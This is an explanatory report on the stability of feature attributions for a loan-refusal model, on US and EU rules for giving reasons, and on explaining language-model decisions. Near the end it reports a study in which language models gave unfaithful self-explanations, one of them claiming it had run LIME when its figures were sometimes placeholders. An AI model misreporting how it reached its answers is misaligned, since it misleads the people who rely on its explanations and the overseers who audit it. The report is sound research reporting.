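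This method lowers accuracy because the classifier has to work with most of its input missing. Xue and colleagues prepared their models by retraining them on partly blank inputs, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ fell. It fell most for ResNet50, a convolutional image network, and less for Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and the language model RoBERTa. The guarantees also understated how stable the selections were. When Xue and colleagues searched for combinations of restored features that would change the prediction, many selections gave the same prediction until about half of the input was restored.

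The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an auditor can't rely on it when checking a lender's explanations unless the lender agrees to replace its existing model with the smoothed one.

### Estimating how often the prediction holds

Jin and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and estimate stability instead of guaranteeing it. They define soft stability by the stability rate, the share of all ways to restore up to $r$ features that keep the prediction the same. In one of their examples, a vision model recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to coral reef.

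Their algorithm draws random sets of up to $r$ features, restores each set in turn, and counts how often the prediction survives. The number of draws comes from the same formula as in the test for typical input changes. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2} = 184.4,$$

or 185 draws. If the prediction survives in 170 of them, the estimated rate is 92%, and the true rate is probably above 82%. The method costs no accuracy because it doesn't change the model.

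Jin and colleagues also describe how to certify "hard" stability, meaning that no set of up to $r$ restored features changes the prediction. If none of $N$ sampled sets changes it, they conclude with high confidence that at most a small share of all such sets would. This doesn't rule out a set that changes the prediction, whereas Xue and colleagues' guarantee does for the smoothed classifier.

The stability rate can also be high when restoring small sets of features often changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided pictures into 196 patches and selected the top quarter, leaving 147 unselected. There are 529,544 ways to restore up to three of these, and 98% of them restore exactly three. If each patch changed the prediction when restored alone, the rate could still be above 99.9%. An analyst who cares about single features should test them separately, which here would take only 147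 runs.

The rate also compares each prediction with the one from the selected features alone, not with the original prediction. If the model originally predicts a turtle but predicts a coral reef from those features, the explanation can be perfectly stable for the wrong prediction. Xue and colleagues separately check that the selected features reproduce the original prediction, and anyone who reports a stability rate should do the same. The number of selected features also has to be fixed in advance, because selecting all of them would pass trivially.

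In Jin and colleagues' experiments on images, selections from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from two gradient-based methods, and all four methods did better than random selection. On short texts, the methods were harder to tell apart. Mild smoothing, which keeps at least half of the features on average, often raised the stability rate and mostly preserved accuracy. Keeping only a quarter reduced accuracy much more. A developer who can change the model can therefore gain some stability without the heavy smoothing that Xue and colleagues' guarantees require.

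All these tests can create unrealistic inputs, as baseline removal does. In tabular data, zero may be a real and unusual value, so it makes more sense to replace removed features with values from background rows rather than zeros.

Ben's model is small enough to test this way without sampling. If the lender gives him savings and loan duration as reasons, the other four features can be restored in only 16 combinations. With 500 background rows, that takes at most 8,000 model runs. Suppose the model refuses 60% of the filled-in applicants who share Ben's savings and loan duration, and 95% of those who also share his employment. Employment then contributes more to his refusal than its fifth place in the ranking suggests, and the lender should consider giving it as a reason.

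## Reporting attributions for a deployed model

Ben's lender now knows more about his feature ranking than it could fit in a letter. Some of this information belongs in the letter, some belongs in the lender's own records, and some matters only to an auditor. How to divide it depends on what each reader will do with the ranking and, for credit decisions, on the law.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

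In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must give them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the notice rules, requires a lender to disclose every principal reason for a refusal. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. There is no fixed number, but the bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

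The interpretation doesn't mention the order of the reasons, so only the choice of features matters for a notice. The relevant tests are the top-three Jaccard distance between reruns on the deployed model and Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure for verifying a set of features. In Ben's case, checking account and credit amount are tied for third. Listing both makes four reasons, which is safer than picking one and perhaps leaving out a principal reason.

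Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable ones for scoring systems, and accepts any other whose results are substantially similar to either. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, under two choices of background data. The choice can reverse the order, as these invented figures show:

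| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, near the pass mark | Shortfall from all | Shortfall from near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Loan duration | 20 | 35 | 32 | 15 | 12 |

A lender can therefore defend either order, but it should choose the background before seeing the results and use the same one for everybody. The interpretation doesn't explain how to judge "substantially similar" for a model with interactions.

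The accuracy rule also limits the use of some methods from earlier sections. Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, which can't be a reason for refusal because the lender never scored it. Averaging over retrained models has the same problem unless the lender deploys the average. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests telling an applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the primary risk factors, and calls this notice compliant. If the deployed model uses only income, the notice names a factor that played no part in the refusal.

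If a lender automatically refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, Regulation B requires it to disclose the bankruptcy. SHAP can give a decisive feature a score of zero, as it does in Létoffé and colleagues' regression tree, so the lender should check for automatic-refusal rules directly.

A lender has to retrain its own model to find out how often its notices would change, because it can't predict this from correlations alone. In the loan-refusal simulation from *The Attribution Impossibility*, where five types of income had a correlation of 0.7, the top two reasons were unstable for 71.8% of refused applicants. In another simulation, with only income and debt-to-income ratio, 20% of reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9.

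US supervisors have required lenders to give accurate reasons for credit decisions without saying how to compute them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that use AI or complex credit models not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons don't specifically and accurately identify the real ones. The bureau has since marked the circular as archived, but the official interpretation contains the same accuracy requirement. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from US bank supervisors, predates LIME and SHAP and so prescribes neither.

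No US rule described here requires a stability test. But if the reasons change every time the lender reruns its software, the lender will have trouble showing that the reasons it sent were accurate.

### A clinician reading a risk score

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, and SHAP ranks lactate, breathing rate and white cell count highest. Rerunning SHAP with a different random seed replaces breathing rate with creatinine, a measure of kidney function. A doctor who uses the list to decide what to recheck could choose different measurements depending on the seed.

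The hospital should first rerun the explanation for that patient. It can then run the 59-sample test with small input changes, about as large as the laboratory's measurement error. Retraining matters too, because doctors learn from many cases what a model usually responds to, and an update can make that experience misleading.

Evidence on how often medical rankings are unstable is limited. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports instability in six of the nine datasets it classes as healthcare, using the same single-pair standard as its larger survey, but one of the nine is about biodegradable chemicals and another is about software defects.

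Doctors may also mistake the listed measurements for causes of the illness, and no stability test can detect that error. Ben can change the lender's decision by changing an input because the decision depends on the model, but a patient's illness doesn't. A drug that brings down a fever may lower the predicted risk of sepsis while the infection continues. The display should therefore describe the list as the measurements that moved the model's prediction, not as causes or things to treat.

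### An audit for reliance on a protected trait

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses postal code as a stand-in for race, and fails any model for which SHAP ranks postal code among the top three features. If postal code makes the top three in 60% of runs, a lender that runs SHAP five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one ranking that passes. The auditor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and see the results of all of them.

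Better still, the auditor can base the verdict on two checks that don't use rank: whether postal code's score exceeds a set limit, allowing for sampling noise, and how much the predictions change when the postal code is changed directly. A feature's rank depends on the other features' scores, so postal code can fall from third place to fifth without the model relying on it any less.

*The Attribution Impossibility* goes further and presents a theorem that such audits are coin flips. It concludes that when a proxy for a protected trait is collinear with an ordinary feature of similar importance, a single-model audit flags the proxy half the time. This overstates the result in two ways. The randomness comes from retraining, so it doesn't affect an auditor who examines the one model that the lender uses. The odds are also even only if the two features are equally important on average, and the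 theorem allows a gap of up to about two standard deviations of the retraining noise. With a gap of one standard deviation, 84% of retrained models would rank the same feature first. The theorem is still a good reason not to clear a lender's future models on the basis of its current one.

If the lender has left race itself out of the inputs, the auditor can use conditional removal, but as noted earlier, a nonzero score for a feature doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

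In April 2026, a US CFPB rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

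Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for disparate treatment and proxies, and notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. While the rule stands, liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act depends more on whether a model uses a proxy than on whether its outcomes are unequal. Attribution audits try to detect proxy use, so their errors now matter more.

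### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, notes that this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision.

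The two articles apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that contain Article 13 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, which would include many medical devices. The delay was partly meant to give companies standards to follow before the requirements begin, and those standards are still being developed (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

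Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in a postponed section. Most medical devices are classified as high-risk under product-safety law rather than through that list, so Article 86 generally gives patients no right to an explanation when these devices are used in their care.

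EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian customer could not get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

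The two articles and the ruling don't prescribe an attribution method or a stability test. SHAP is poorly suited to the court's suggestion, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score may predict the effect of a change no better than guessing. Running the model on changed data shows that effect directly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that Article 13 requires providers to disclose unstable rankings, because the instructions for a high-risk system must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights. (It cites point (3)(b)(ii), but the wording is in point (iii).) The argument is reasonable for a provider that supplies SHAP rankings with a credit model. But Article 13 doesn't require rankings, and the paper acknowledges that regulators haven't reviewed its interpretation.

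### A template for the lender's records

The record should let someone else repeat the explanation and see which ranks are uncertain. The right-hand column continues Ben's invented example.

| Entry | What to record | Ben's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the scores compare | Why the model's predicted probability of default for Ben is 0.353 above the average for the background applicants |
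| Model | Version, output and feature encoding | Version in use on the day of the refusal; probability of default; six features, none grouped |
| Removal technique | Baseline, marginal or conditional | Marginal |
| Background data | Which rows, how the lender chose them and where it stores them | Five random samples of 100 past applicants, stored with the application |
| Draws | Feature subsets and model runs | All 64 subsets with 500 rows, so 32,000 runs |
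| Seeds | What each seed controls, and the software version | Five seeds for background rows; none for subsets, because the calculation includes them all |
| Changes on rerun | Differences in the leading feature and the top three | Leading feature differs in 4 of 10 pairs of runs, top three in 6 of 10 |
| Changes after small edits | Which edits, and how often the list changes | Same top four in all 59 small random changes to savings and checking account |
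| Changes on retraining | Number of models, and which features change order | Savings ahead of loan duration in 3 of 5 models |
| Ties | Gaps that are too small to settle | Checking account and credit amount: gap 0.0014, standard error 0.0038 |
| Check on the reasons | How often the listed features alone produce the same decision | The model refuses 97% of filled-in applicants who share Ben's top four features |

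In the last entry, Ben's top four features reach 97% without his employment, so the lender has a good case for leaving employment out of the reasons.

Ben's letter can be much shorter. It should give savings, loan duration, checking account and credit amount as the reasons, and it can add that the last two counted about equally.

Repeating the explanation is practical for a model like this. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers, with 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets each. At that rate, one run takes about 9.6 seconds per borrower and five runs take about 48 seconds. The lender can do the retraining test once for each version of the model and reuse the retrained models for every applicant.

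*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a shorter disclosure. It names a group of correlated features, gives the estimated rate at which retraining reverses their order, and tells the reader to treat them as "interchangeable contributors". It also states that the ranking between groups is stable. A longer version includes the group's total contribution.

A lender could usefully add the flip rate and the group total to its record. But the wording covers only instability from retraining, so a reader wouldn't learn that another background could reverse the order. It also treats features as tied because they are correlated, whereas Ben's tie depends on two nearly equal scores, whether or not the features are correlated. "Interchangeable" can be wrong for the one model the lender uses. The claim of stability between groups is based on the paper's Z-test, which doesn't rule out frequent reversals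 in individual retrained models.

### When the deployed model is a language model

A bank might use a language model to decide whether two customer records describe the same person. The features are then pieces of text, and the analyst has to choose their size. Single words give the most detail, but deleting a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Removing whole fields or passages leaves more natural text, and there are far fewer of them. For an answer based on eight retrieved passages, there are only 256 subsets to evaluate.

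The output also needs a definition. A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can get different answers. The best quantity to explain is the probability of a particular answer, such as "yes". If the provider doesn't reveal that probability, the analyst has to estimate it from repeated answers, which adds a lot of noise. In the earlier example, each feature needed 769 draws when single draws had a variance of 0.04. If both coalition values in a draw come from single random yes-or-no answers, the variance can rise by up to 0.5, to 0.54, which would increase the number of draws to about 10,400.

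At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. This removes most of the randomness but changes what the attribution measures. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55. At temperature zero the answer is still "yes", so leave-one-out gives the sentence a score of zero. In a deployed system that samples its answers, the same removal would change many answers from "yes" to "no".

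Every coalition value requires at least one query, so long inputs need many queries. In one dataset of camera listings, records averaged 229 words. Removing one word at a time from a record of that length takes 230 queries, including one for the full text, and doesn't test the removal of any combination of words.

### Asking the model for its own reasons

Asking the language model which features mattered takes much less computation than altering the input and querying the model again. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the task of deciding whether two records match, using ten datasets and three models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B.

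One of the comparison methods, LEMON, masks or replaces parts of the records and fits a linear model, as LIME does. Another, CERTA, copies values from a different record until the answer changes, then counts how often each field was necessary for the change. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed growing proportions of the highest-ranked features and tracked how quickly accuracy at finding matches fell. They reported the area under the curve of accuracy against the proportion removed, so lower values are better. They also used the methods to generate edits to a record that should reverse the answer, and counted how often the edits worked.

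| Measure | Self-explanations | LEMON, CERTA and similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Share of whole-field edits that reversed the answer | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

The faithfulness test somewhat favours LEMON and CERTA, because they choose features by altering the input and the test also alters it. But the edits are a fair test of what self-explanations claim, and up to about a third of the edits failed.

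Self-explanations also changed with the wording of the request. The researchers compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

When asked how it had calculated its scores, ChatGPT-5 usually reported running LIME, but in several cases it reported that the numbers were illustrative placeholders. Claude described a rule of thumb and reported that it hadn't run the full algorithm. Llama's descriptions changed from record to record. With two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when an investigator most needs them. The faithfulness of CERTA's explanations hardly depended on whether the answer was right.

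A lender that used a language model to refuse loans therefore couldn't rely on the model's own explanation of its decisions to meet Regulation B's accuracy rule. These results may not carry over to newer models, but the lender can run the same removal test on its own model.

Less is known about the stability of the more faithful methods. Teofili and colleagues repeated every experiment five times at temperature zero, and their measures varied by less than 5%. Those were averages over many records, so individual rankings could have changed more.

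They also compared CERTA's ranking of whole fields with a ranking based on the average score of each field's words. Kendall's tau averaged only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. If one of a title's ten words scores 0.8 and the others score zero, the title averages 0.08 and ranks below a one-word price that scores 0.2. An analyst should therefore choose the size of the features, such as words or whole fields, before looking at the results, and record the choice.

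Some evidence on retraining also comes from attention scores, which are not removal-based. *The Attribution Impossibility* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad".

To reduce token use, Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid called ELLMER. It collects self-explanations from all three prompts, keeps the features they mention most often, and tests only those with LEMON or CERTA. It was nearly as faithful as the full methods and used roughly a tenth as many tokens, or fewer.

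This saving is sensible for routine explanations but risky for an audit. If a model relies on a customer's surname but never mentions it, ELLMER may never test the surname. An auditor should therefore add every suspected proxy to the list by hand.
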